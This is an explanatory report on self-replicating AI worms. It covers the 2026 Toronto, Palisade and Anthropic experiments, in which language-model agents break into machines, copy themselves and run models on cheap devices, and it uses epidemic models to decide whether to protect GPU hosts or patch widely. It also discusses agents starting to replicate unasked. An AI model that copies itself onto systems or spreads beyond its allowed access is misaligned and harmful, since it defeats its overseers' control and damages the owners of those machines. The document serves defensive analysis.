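# Where to intervene against self-replicating AI agents when hosts differ in computing power

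## What an AI worm is and why its hosts are unequal

An AI worm is software that copies itself from one machine to another and decides how to do so using a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In 2026, groups at the University of Toronto, Palisade Research and the AI company Anthropic all published experiments with self-copying AI on their own test networks.

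The machines that a worm infects are its hosts, and an AI worm's hosts differ greatly in computing power. A few may have the powerful chips that a capable model needs. Most are devices such as cameras, routers and TV boxes, which can pass the infection on but cannot run such a model. Network defenders therefore have to decide whether to concentrate on the few powerful machines or to fix everything.

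### A worm with one way in

Ordinary worms are much older than language models. *Worm*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, defines a worm as a self-replicating program that travels across networks without a host file or any action by a user. A virus has to attach itself to an existing program or file. Some worms are used to build botnets, which are sets of compromised machines that someone other than their owners uses. *Botnet*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes a criminal managing the infected computers remotely.

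WannaCry, a traditional worm, struck on 12 May 2017. It encrypted files on Windows computers and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported in its *Investigation* (2017) that the worm affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 trusts that run health services in England, disrupted another 46, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

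Every copy of WannaCry relied on the same flaw in Windows and had no other way to infect a machine once that flaw was patched. Microsoft had released the patch in March, two months before the attack. On the day of the attack, Microsoft told customers in *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) that machines with automatic updates switched on were already protected. It also took what it called the highly unusual step of issuing the patch for old versions of Windows, such as XP, that it no longer generally supported.

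So patching could have stopped WannaCry, but many vulnerable machines hadn't been patched. A kill switch stopped it that evening instead. The program checked whether a certain web domain was live and shut itself down if so, and a security researcher activated the domain. The National Audit Office found that every infected health service organisation had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems, and that most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. The health service's IT body had sent out critical alerts in March and April, but the health department had no formal way of checking whether anyone had acted on them. Of the 88 trusts that had undergone an on-site security assessment before the attack, none had passed.

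### How many machines have to be safe

Defenders do not need to protect every host, because an outbreak dies out if each infected host causes fewer than one new infection on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, R. An outbreak can grow when R is above 1.

Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, derived R for a model of worms like WannaCry. In their model it comes to

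R = (β / μ) × (share of hosts still susceptible)

where β is the rate at which an infected host infects others when all of them are vulnerable, and μ is the rate at which infected hosts recover, that is, the rate at which someone finds and removes the worm.

Suppose an infected host causes one new infection every two days and stays infected for four days. Then R is 2 while every host is vulnerable. One infection leads to two, then four, then eight, and the tenth round alone brings 1,024. If defenders protect half the hosts, half of the attempted infections fail, R drops to 1, and each infected host only replaces itself. If they protect more than half, the outbreak shrinks. In general, the protected share has to exceed 1 − 1/R, which is a half at R = 2 and three quarters at R = 4.

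A host counts as protected only if the protection works. At R = 2, more than half of hosts must be protected, so if a patch works on only 80% of the machines meant to receive it, the patching campaign has to cover more than 62.5% of hosts. Measures other than patching also count. The National Audit Office noted that properly managed firewalls would have guarded organisations against WannaCry whether or not they had patched.

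Cleaning changes μ. If defenders in the example found and cleaned each infected machine in under two days instead of four, R would fall below 1 without any patching. This assumes, as Chernikova and colleagues' model does, that a cleaned machine stays clean, but a machine with the same hole still open could catch the worm again.

An outbreak does not end as soon as R falls below 1. With 100 infected hosts and R at 0.9, the next round brings 90 new infections and the one after that brings 81. The total reaches about 1,000 before the worm is gone.

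Some evidence suggests that real worms follow this kind of arithmetic. Chernikova and colleagues ran WannaCry on 51 virtual machines under 15 settings, and their model fitted the records better than three standard epidemic models in 14 of the 15 cases. The worm infected only 14% to 29% of the addresses it contacted, and they suggest that some of the machines may have been immune. In simulations on larger networks of various shapes, outbreaks starting from a single host stayed negligible below the threshold their theory predicted.

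The simple formula assumes that every host can contact every other and that all hosts are alike. The paper defends the first assumption for a single local network. The second is reasonable for WannaCry, since one vulnerable Windows computer spread the worm about as well as another, but it describes an AI worm poorly.

### What changes with a language model

University of Toronto professor David Lie told Mogensen (2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*) that worms before AI could only follow their designers' instructions, whereas one that runs on AI "can learn". In the Toronto group's prototype, a language model uses what the worm has found out about each target to devise an attack suited to it. Fixing one vulnerability is therefore no longer enough to protect a machine that has others.

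The experiment suggests that patching still helps, but that each patch protects a host less against an AI worm than against WannaCry. One patch made a host safe from WannaCry, whereas a host is safe from an AI worm only when every hole the model could find and use is closed. Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity, went further in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026), concluding that patching cannot defeat the worm because it does not depend on any single class of vulnerability. The experiment does not establish this, since the test network was full of deliberately vulnerable machines with no active defences. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy, pointed out in the same article that the prototype's skill lay in choosing among known weaknesses, and he still recommends prompt patching, strong passwords and multifactor authentication. Lie expects AI to uncover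 hidden vulnerabilities too, and also to help defenders repair them.

The second change is that the language model has to run somewhere. A model consists mostly of its weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. The glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anybody can download. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can refuse requests or cut off an account. This isn't possible with an open-weight model because no company controls where it runs, as *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) notes.

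Inference needs a lot of memory. To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to sit in memory that the processor can read quickly, because it works through a large part of them to produce each word. In common formats a weight takes up one or two bytes, so a model with 26 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, fills 26 to 52 gigabytes. One of the models in Palisade's experiment took up about 119 gigabytes, while a cheap Android TV box has 4 gigabytes of memory.

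Graphics processing units (GPUs) were first designed for computer graphics, but they are well suited to running AI models because they do many calculations in parallel. Data-centre GPUs have tens of gigabytes of fast memory or more. A high-compute host is a machine, usually with a GPU, that can run a capable model at useful speed by itself, and a low-power device is one that cannot.

The Toronto prototype uses both kinds of host. Infected machines with GPUs do the reasoning, for themselves and for lightweight copies of the worm on devices too weak to run a model. These weaker devices extend the worm's reach to places without GPUs. Vazdar described a camera in this arrangement as "a thinking node in the attack network", though the reasoning happens on other machines. A device that loses contact with every high-compute host has no access to that reasoning.

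### Released by a person, or self-started

A person could release an AI worm, as somebody released the WannaCry worm, and criminals are the obvious candidates. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it carry out long tasks by itself, could also start copying itself without being asked. Researchers call this longstanding concern autonomous replication and adaptation. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), the write-up of Anthropic's experiments, connects that work to this concern.

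The experiments of 2026 show what models can do when told, not that a model would start by itself. In Palisade's paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), agents broke into vulnerable machines and set up working copies of themselves there. But the researchers had instructed them to replicate and had pointed them at the targets, as Live Science stressed in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's tests, where the programs had explicit orders to spread and the target machines required no login. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the realistic near-term worry is criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack, which seems right on this evidence.

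Whether a criminal released the worm or an agent started copying itself makes little difference to where to defend. Either way, the copies need machines they can break into and somewhere to run inference, and R counts infections regardless of the motive behind the first one. A GPU server that withstands a criminal's worm will also withstand a self-started agent that uses the same methods.

A worm released by a person differs in minor ways from an agent that starts spreading on its own. Police can arrest a person, and a person whose first worm fails can release another. A self-started agent would probably begin on a high-compute host, since that is where capable models run, which is some extra reason to watch those machines closely. The largest models are the least likely to spread far because they need data centres, where, as Nolan observes, their developers can more easily monitor them and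 shut them down.

### The few or the many

Is it better, then, to defend the few high-compute hosts or to patch widely?

A hospital group might have 20 GPU servers and 5,000 cameras, printers and other small devices. The servers have administrators and keep logs, and a small team could secure all 20 in the time it takes to list the other devices. Some of those devices will no longer get updates from their makers, and some will be ones nobody remembers installing. WannaCry showed how badly a large organisation can do at patching all its machines, even with a free patch and two months' warning. Against an AI worm, one patch per device may not be enough. If all the worm's reasoning runs on GPU machines, keeping it off those 20 servers leaves every infected camera with nothing to direct it. Zhou and Freeman call data-centre GPUs "a clear, high-value target" for such malware.

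Anthropic's researchers also make the best argument against guarding only the GPUs, which is that expensive chips "aren't strictly necessary". They got a 26-billion-parameter model to run, slowly, across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Zhou and Freeman projected in October that small open-weight models would have the skills for end-to-end replication by the end of 2026, and that self-copying versions could follow soon after. Such a worm might take days to double in number, but it would have no central point at which to shut it off. Kurtzer thinks the tests fall well short of showing this. If Anthropic is right, however, a defender who guards only the GPUs leaves most of the network open to the worm.

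Even a worm that depends on GPUs needs only some of them. One forgotten workstation could do the reasoning for many infected cameras, so a defence that focuses on the few machines with GPUs has to find nearly all of them. Missing a device matters less with wide patching, which also keeps out ordinary malware, so the money is not wasted if no AI worm appears.

The disagreement is largely about how well low-power devices can spread the worm without help. The type reproduction number, a version of R for one host type at a time, can be used to calculate how much this matters. If infected cameras and TV boxes can do nothing without a high-compute host, securing the 20 servers would be enough, provided the worm can't reach a GPU somewhere else. If each infected device can infect more than one other low-power device on average without a GPU, the worm will keep growing however well the servers are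 protected.

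## Sorting hosts by what they contribute to the spread

Before choosing between the few high-compute hosts and the many weak ones, a defender needs to know how much the worm's spread depends on the high-compute hosts. They may be necessary, meaning the outbreak dies out without them; accelerating, meaning the worm keeps growing without them, but more slowly; or dispensable, meaning it spreads about as fast without them.

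Suppose a worm has infected 100 cameras and uses GPU servers to do its reasoning. Each camera causes two new infections in two days. The defenders then secure every server. The servers were necessary if each camera now causes only half an infection on average, because the 100 cameras then lead to 50 more infections, then 25, and the outbreak ends after about 100 further infections. They were accelerating if each camera still causes two infections but takes eight days instead of two. Securing them slows the worm, so the round that ends on the eighth day brings 200 infections instead of 1,600, but the worm keeps spreading. The servers were dispensable if the cameras still cause as many infections as quickly as before, in which case securing the same number of printers would have had the same effect.

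What a host contributes to the spread depends on the worm as well as the host. A worm whose model needs 80 gigabytes of memory may need a GPU server, while one whose model runs on a phone may spread without it.

### What would settle it

The direct test is to release the same worm on the same network twice, with the high-compute hosts vulnerable the first time and protected the second. The worm must have no other source of reasoning. If it can reach a GPU outside the network, it will keep spreading when the ones inside are protected, and those will look dispensable even though the worm needs a GPU somewhere. Protecting any host also removes a target, so a third release, with the same number of ordinary hosts protected instead, would show how much of the difference comes from the lost reasoning. The runs also have to last long enough to distinguish slow growth from none.

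In a real outbreak, defenders could learn something similar from any part of the network that they have cut off from every GPU, inside or outside the network. If infections there keep multiplying, the weak devices sustain the worm by themselves. Defenders could also use counts of who infected whom to fill in the next-generation matrix, a table of how many infections one infected host of a given type causes in each host type.

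None of the three main experiments of 2026 made this comparison. They provide only indirect evidence, based on where each worm's reasoning came from and which machines it reached.

### Twenty hosts in a week, on outside reasoning

The only one of these experiments to mix strong and weak hosts on one network is the Toronto group's. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and smart devices, and designated five of them as GPU hosts. They released their worm there in 15 separate runs of seven days each. On average it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took control of 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4 of them, which is 62% of the network. (The paper gives 73.8% as the share of the network that the worm took control of, but that is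 23.1 out of 31.3. Out of 33 hosts it is 70%.)

Copies made further copies, for five generations on average and seven at most. Only 44% of single attempts gave the worm control of the target, but other copies could try again later. Once the worm controlled a host, it copied itself there 88% of the time. It also gained control in 41 of 67 attempts on three hosts whose flaws became public only after the model's training had ended, so defenders can't assume that a worm will fail against flaws newer than its model's training data.

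The worm took about five days to reach half the network. Guan and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds of language model calls that each target required, which suggests that the supply of reasoning limited the speed of the spread. The growth curve is consistent with this explanation. An outbreak with R above 1 normally speeds up at first, but this one grew in a straight line and then flattened. Copies waiting for a fixed amount of reasoning would produce that pattern, but so might a network of only 33 hosts, where the easy targets soon run out.

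The supply was fixed because the researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run all 15 experiments at once, so they served all the reasoning from a shared pool outside the test network. The five "GPU hosts" had no GPUs attached. A worm that captured one could launch further copies from it, as from any other machine, but gained no reasoning capacity. Each run could make roughly ten requests at a time from the start, which the researchers compare to a worm that already holds a small number of GPU machines. They acknowledge that a worm starting from a single such machine might spread more slowly.

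Every run left all 33 hosts vulnerable, and the paper leaves the effect of GPU host density on the spread to future work. Protecting the five designated hosts would have removed 15% of the worm's targets without reducing its ability to reason. That result would have made GPU hosts look dispensable, even though the worm cannot reason without them.

A separate test with real GPUs measured how often the worm could set up its own language model on a captured machine. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Copying the worm without a local model succeeded in 93.8% of the same attempts. The researchers gave the worm administrator access to the hosts, so the 68.8% figure leaves out the break-in. Multiplying it by the 44% success rate for break-ins gives about 30% for breaking in and setting up a model. This is only a rough estimate because the two numbers come from different sets of hosts and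 a spreading worm can try more than once.

Nobody has yet shown this worm running entirely on GPUs that it captured itself, with no pool to fall back on, or shown what happens when it loses those GPUs. If defenders remove every GPU host that the worm can reach, no machine is left to do the reasoning. Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of infected hosts would not neutralise the worm, because the survivors would share out the reasoning among the remaining GPU machines, but this can't hold for every subset. In the experiment, all the copies' requests to the pool passed through the first infected machine, which made it a single point of failure, but no run tested switching it off.

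The design therefore implies that GPU hosts, as a group, are necessary for the spread, though no trial has confirmed this. The group includes machines outside the network, so a hospital that secured its 20 GPU servers would also have to stop infected cameras from reaching GPUs outside its network.

### When every target can run the model

Every target in Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* could run the model the agent was copying, so the experiments included no weak devices. Each target ran a web application with one easily exploited flaw, and an attempt counted as a success when the new copy answered requests.

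The researchers tested four open-weight Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the Qwen names, the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied the largest Qwen model instead.

| Model | Attempts, leaving out refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
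|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 | 33% |

Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert who spoke to Live Science, said the trend was new, with Anthropic's models going from 6% to 81% within a year. Some models often refused, including the largest Qwen model, which did so in 77 of its 124 runs. The Qwen results matter more than Anthropic's for sorting hosts, because a worm can carry an open-weight model with it. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did at least as well as the one more than four times its size, and needed one data-centre GPU instead of two.

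That smaller model also made a chain of copies. Starting from one machine in Canada, it spread to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. In a more controlled version with the largest Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

Multiplying these success rates by the number of targets each copy attempts gives a reproduction number. A copy that succeeds a third of the time and attempts four targets makes 1.3 new copies on average, enough for an outbreak to grow. At a 6% success rate, it would have to attempt 17 targets to average more than one new copy. The experiments gave each agent one target at a time, so they don't measure how many targets a worm would find in the wild. The paper suggests that the main bottleneck is probably finding GPU servers that are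 reachable and easy to break into, because few servers facing the internet have suitable GPUs.

High-compute hosts are necessary to this worm because it has no others. A camera can't hold the model, and the design includes no lightweight copy that could run on the camera and rely on a model elsewhere for reasoning. Protecting every machine that can run the model would therefore leave the worm without a host.

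High-compute hosts are few on a typical network, but there may be more of them than a defender expects. The two smaller Qwen models that succeeded have fewer than 40 billion parameters, which the research group Epoch AI treats as the limit for top consumer graphics cards. Palisade ran them on a data-centre GPU and did not try a consumer card, but a gaming PC or a video editor's workstation might qualify as a high-compute host for this kind of worm. Guan and colleagues, whose model needs an 80-gigabyte GPU, estimate that the chipmaker Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, and that most of these have enough memory.

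### Reasoning without a GPU

Anthropic's researchers looked for a worm that doesn't need such a machine. Zhou and Freeman report two demonstrations that are easy to confuse but prove different things.

In one demonstration, a 26-billion-parameter model shared among 15 TV boxes ran at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, so at this speed the model would need almost half an hour to write a page. The demonstration shows that a group of low-power devices can run a fairly capable model together. It doesn't show a worm, because the boxes did not infect anything. People had set up the model on them by hand, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI.

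In the other demonstration, which did involve spread, the researchers planted a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials and, according to 量子位, seven in the fifth. The worm installed a separate model with 8 billion parameters on each device. GLM-5.2 is far too large for a cheap TV box and presumably ran on other hardware. Nolan reports that the smaller open-weight models the team tested could manage individual steps but couldn't string them together.

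The TV boxes ran their own model but didn't spread it, and a large model copied a small one onto the emulated devices. To show that a worm doesn't need high-compute hosts, an experiment would need weak devices to spread the worm using only models they can run themselves.

Small models can already do part of this. A 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, but the nine included a Mac and a PC with a high-end gaming GPU, so the result is limited evidence about cheap gadgets. In a test over six generations of copies, the same model's success rate at this step rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. Zhou and Freeman's forecast for the end of 2026 assumes that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer keep improving at their past rate. The forecast concerns skill, and hardware speed is a separate obstacle, since a more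 skilful 26-billion-parameter model would still produce 0.39 tokens a second on those 15 boxes.

At 0.39 tokens a second, a group of 15 boxes produces about 34,000 tokens a day. To double in five days, it would have to infect 15 more boxes using only about 11,000 tokens on each. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of model calls per target, and 300 calls would leave fewer than 40 tokens per call. Zhou and Freeman's estimate that the number of infected devices would double in a matter of days is therefore believable for gadgets that are easy to enter and similar to one another, but hard to believe for the varied machines of an office network, at least with this model on this hardware.

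A smaller model would be faster but less reliable. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as in one TV box. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, more than 30 times as fast as the pooled boxes, but failed two of eight simple checks. In one, it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of three devices. A version with 4 billion parameters didn't fit in memory alongside the computer's normal work. One evening of testing household commands on one device is slim evidence, but a model that can't stick to such a short list seems unlikely to carry out a long series of steps on an unfamiliar machine.

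量子位 also reports a calculation by Anthropic's researchers about Kimwolf, a botnet that had more than two million devices at its peak, most of them cheap TV boxes and routers. If each group of 15 devices ran one copy of the 26-billion-parameter model, the botnet could run about 133,000 copies, with a combined output equal to that of some 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU. One GPU would therefore match 50,000 infected devices, and a server with eight of them would match 400,000. The speed measured on the TV boxes would widen the gap further. Even a worm that could run on TV boxes alone would spread much faster with a few captured servers, unless something other than reasoning limited its spread.

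No later demonstration of a small model replicating by itself appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest work, *Tiny Enough to Break In* (August 2026), is slightly older. It tested an 8-billion-parameter model as the controller of an intrusion tool in three runs against one deliberately vulnerable machine, and had two repeatable successes. However, the researchers did not run the tool without the model, so they cannot show that the model contributed anything, and they concede that simple hand-written rules would plausibly have done as well. The replication experiments have a similar gap, since nobody has removed the GPUs to see what changes.

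### What the easy targets do to the answer

Kurtzer's complaints about explicit orders and missing logins apply to Anthropic's second demonstration. In the post that Nolan quotes, Kurtzer called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and added that it still fell short of its headline. The researchers concede much of this. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. Saxton notes that the researchers treat the results as an upper bound because the devices required no authentication, and quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

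The other two teams also tested their agents under easy conditions. Palisade's targets had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and they stored login details in places where, as Palisade acknowledges, real web applications rarely keep them. The deliberately vulnerable hosts on the Toronto network could all reach one another, which Guan and colleagues describe as a worst case. They say their results don't measure the worm's ability to find scarce targets on a well-defended network.

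Easy targets raise the number of infections from every kind of host, and they can also change which case a host falls into. If each camera on a test network infects 1.5 other cameras without help from a GPU, the GPU servers there are at most accelerating. On a real network where a password protects half of those cameras, each camera infects only 0.75 others, and the same servers become necessary. Testing on open devices therefore tends to make GPUs look less important than they are.

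How far to correct for this depends on how many real devices can be accessed without authentication. Kimwolf suggests that many can, at least among the cheapest gadgets, so an unauthenticated target is realistic. Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown self-replication without a data centre, but his objection doesn't affect the TV-box result, because that test only checked whether the hardware could run the model.

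For the worms that researchers have built, a defender should treat high-compute hosts as necessary, and should count the GPUs that a worm could reach outside the network as well as those inside. The TV boxes are a reason to expect that these hosts will become accelerating rather than necessary, but the evidence that they will become dispensable is much thinner. Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes each, while Anthropic's imagined worm would take days to double. The two worms would face different targets, but a gap that wide suggests that GPUs would still make a large difference to speed. Defenders should watch for a model that is small enough to run on a group of cheap devices and can carry out every step against password-protected targets without help from a larger model.

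| Experiment | Case | Basis for placing it there | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues, 15 runs on a mixed network | Necessary | Copies without a GPU cannot reason, and a GPU pool outside the network served them all | Spread with the pool removed or the GPU hosts protected |
| Guan and colleagues, 32 attempts on GPU hosts | Necessary | The worm can supply itself with reasoning only from hosts like these | Breaking in and setting up a model in one sequence |
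| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* | Necessary | Every target had to be able to run the model | Finding suitable GPU servers in the wild |
| Zhou and Freeman, eight emulated devices | Necessary, provisionally | A model too large for cheap devices did the work | The same spread with a small model in charge |
| Zhou and Freeman, 15 TV boxes | Accelerating, if a worm could spread this way | The model ran without a GPU, but very slowly | Any spread at all |

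## Calculating how many hosts must be protected

When all hosts are alike, an outbreak dies out once defenders protect more than 1 − 1/R of them. If a few machines run most of an AI worm's reasoning, defenders also need to know what fraction of those machines to protect. Epidemiologists can calculate this kind of fraction for diseases that infect several kinds of host, which is useful when a vaccination campaign can reach only one kind.

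### Four numbers instead of one

The calculation starts from the next-generation matrix, which has four entries when there are two types of host. High-compute hosts are labelled G, for GPU, and low-power devices L. The entry k_GL is the average number of new G infections that one infected L device causes while it stays infected, on a network where nearly every host is still vulnerable. The first letter is the type of host that catches the worm, and the second is the type that passes it on.

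The network in this example has 10,000 hosts, of which 100 are GPU servers (G) and 9,900 are cameras (L). All the numbers are invented.

| | Caused by one infected server | Caused by one infected camera |
|---|---|---|
| New server infections | k_GG = 0.8 | k_GL = 0.2 |
| New camera infections | k_LG = 10 | k_LL = 0.5 |

Neither kind of host could keep this worm going alone, since 0.8 and 0.5 are both below 1. The worm grows because one server infects ten cameras, and those ten cameras together infect two servers.

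Two types of host may be enough even for a network that also has printers, routers and TV boxes. *Potential for Rabies Control through Dog Vaccination in Wildlife-Abundant Communities of Tanzania* simplifies in the same way, with domestic dogs as one type and all other carnivores, from cats to wildlife, as the other. The vaccination campaigns target dogs, and the number of dogs that need the vaccine depends partly on how often other animals infect them, whatever the species of those animals.

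### Why R is the largest eigenvalue

An infected server causes 10.8 infections in total and an infected camera causes 0.7. Averaging these over the network underestimates R, because servers are 1% of all hosts but a far larger share of infected hosts. The network average is 0.01 × 10.8 + 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.8, which would mean that the worm dies out. We can see the servers' larger share by following the worm round by round from one infected server.

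| Round | New servers | New cameras | Total | Growth on the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 10.8 | × 10.8 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 13 | 15.6 | × 1.45 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 32.9 | 37.6 | × 2.40 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 63.6 | 73.9 | × 1.97 |
| 5 | 21.0 | 135.3 | 156.3 | × 2.11 |
| 6 | 43.9 | 277.6 | 321.4 | × 2.06 |

The growth factor fluctuates at first and then settles at 2.07, which is R. The mix of newly infected hosts also settles, at about 6.4 cameras for each server. Averaging 10.8 and 0.7 over that mix, instead of over the whole network, gives the same value of R.

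Mathematicians call this number the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix multiplies a particular mix while leaving its proportions unchanged. Here, one server and 6.4 cameras lead to 2.07 servers and 13.2 cameras, which is 2.07 times as many of each. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz (1990) proposed this as the definition of R in *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0*. R is usually defined as the number of infections caused by a "typical" infected individual, and they wanted to make precise what typical means when individuals differ. Using the server, the most infectious type, would give 10.8 here, which is too high because most of the hosts it infects are cameras, which are less infectious.

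For two types there is a short formula. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2009), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, give one that can be written as

R = ½ × [k_GG + k_LL + √((k_GG − k_LL)² + 4 × k_GL × k_LG)]

With the invented numbers, R is ½ × (1.3 + √8.09), or 2.07. If defenders protect the same share of servers and cameras, every entry in the matrix shrinks by that share, and so does R. To bring R below 1, the share must exceed 1 − 1/2.07, or 51.7%, which comes to 5,175 hosts.

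### Tracing infections back to servers

Protecting only the servers shrinks only the top row of the matrix, so 1 − 1/R no longer gives the share of hosts that must be protected. *The pluses and minuses of R0* (Roberts, 2007) gives the example of a sexually transmitted infection with a high-risk group. Vaccinating part of that group lowers R, but R alone isn't enough to calculate how much of the group needs the vaccine.

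*A new method for estimating the effort required* (Roberts and Heesterbeek, 2003) introduced the solution, now called the type reproduction number, T. For servers, T_G is the number of new server infections that one infected server causes, either directly or through any number of cameras. Each chain of infection ends at the first new server it reaches, so no server infection is counted twice.

*Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers* sets out the reasoning for a disease that passes between two species, and it carries over to servers and cameras:

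1. An infected server infects 0.8 other servers directly.
2. It also infects 10 cameras. Those infect 5 more cameras, which infect 2.5 more, and so on. The total is 10 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), which adds up to 10 / (1 − 0.5), or 20 cameras.
3. Each of the 20 cameras infects 0.2 servers, which adds 4 server infections.

So T_G is 4.8. In general,

T_G = k_GG + k_GL × k_LG / (1 − k_LL)

If defenders protect a share v of the servers, that share of the attempts to infect servers fails, and T_G falls to (1 − v) × T_G. This is below 1 when v exceeds 1 − 1/T_G, which is 79.2% here. Roberts notes that T is below 1 exactly when R is, so stopping the chain of server infections ends the whole outbreak.

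Swapping the letters gives the number for cameras, T_L = 0.5 + 10 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10.5. If defenders protected no servers, they would have to protect 90.5% of the cameras.

| Whom defenders protect | Number used | Share needed | Hosts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and cameras equally | R = 2.07 | 51.7% of all hosts | 5,175 |
| Servers only | T_G = 4.8 | 79.2% of servers | 80 |
| Cameras only | T_L = 10.5 | 90.5% of cameras | 8,958 |

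The percentages alone are misleading, because targeting the servers requires protecting a higher share of them but far fewer machines overall. To compare strategies fairly, *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour*, a study of epidemic control, converts each threshold into a share of the whole population. By that measure, the servers-only plan covers 0.8% of hosts and the cameras-only plan 89.6%. The uniform plan already includes about 52 servers, so in this example protecting another 28 removes the need to protect more than 5,100 cameras. The relative cost of the two plans depends on the cost of protecting each kind of host and how often the protection fails.

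At least 80 servers must be protected. Protecting only 80 leaves T_G at 0.96, and an outbreak that starts on one server would infect about 500 cameras before it died out, according to the same sum. The 500 is an overestimate, because the sum also implies 25 infected servers when only 20 are still vulnerable. With 90 servers protected, the expected outbreak is about two servers and 38 cameras.

The same calculation applies to cleaning. If defenders shorten the time a server stays infected, they reduce the infections it passes on to both servers and cameras. Without any patching, they would have to cut that time by a factor of more than 4.8, for example from ten days to two.

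### When cameras can spread the worm alone

The case for targeting depends on k_LL being below 1. If it is 1.2 instead and the other three entries are unchanged, R is 2.43. Protecting all 100 servers stops them from catching the worm, but each infected camera still infects 1.2 others. R therefore falls only to 1.2, and the outbreak continues.

The formula for T_G does not work in this case because the sum in step 2 becomes 10 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + …), which grows without limit. Putting 1.2 into the formula anyway gives a T_G of −9.2 and a required coverage of 111% of servers. The review *Structure of epidemic models* states that if the second group can reproduce the infection by itself, action restricted to the first group cannot control it. Epidemiologists call such a group a reservoir, which *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* (2002) defines as one or more connected populations or environments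 that can maintain the pathogen permanently.

T_G also rises steeply as k_LL approaches 1, while R hardly moves.

| k_LL | R | Hosts needed if protected equally | T_G | Servers needed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 4,652 | 2.8 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 2.07 | 5,175 | 4.8 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 2.27 | 5,586 | 20.8 | 96 |
| 0.98 | 2.31 | 5,666 | 100.8 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 2.43 | 5,882 | no finite value | protecting all 100 fails |

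A defender can't work out from R alone how many servers to protect. R is similar in the first and last rows, but protecting 65 servers is enough in the first row, while even protecting every server is not enough in the last. Once k_LL reaches 0.9, the plan fails if defenders overlook five servers.

When k_LL is above 1, protecting the servers reduces the amount of broad patching required but does not replace it. With all 100 servers protected, defenders still need to stop just over a sixth of the infections between cameras, which means protecting 1,651 cameras. That makes 1,751 hosts in total, compared with 5,882 under equal protection.

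It also slows the worm's growth. At an R of 2.43 the worm needs about 8 rounds to grow a thousandfold, and at 1.2 it needs about 38. These figures are in rounds rather than days because the matrix gives infections per round, and a round could last an hour or a week. As Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts point out, a high R does not by itself mean fast growth. The matrix can therefore show whether the servers are necessary, but not whether they speed up the worm.

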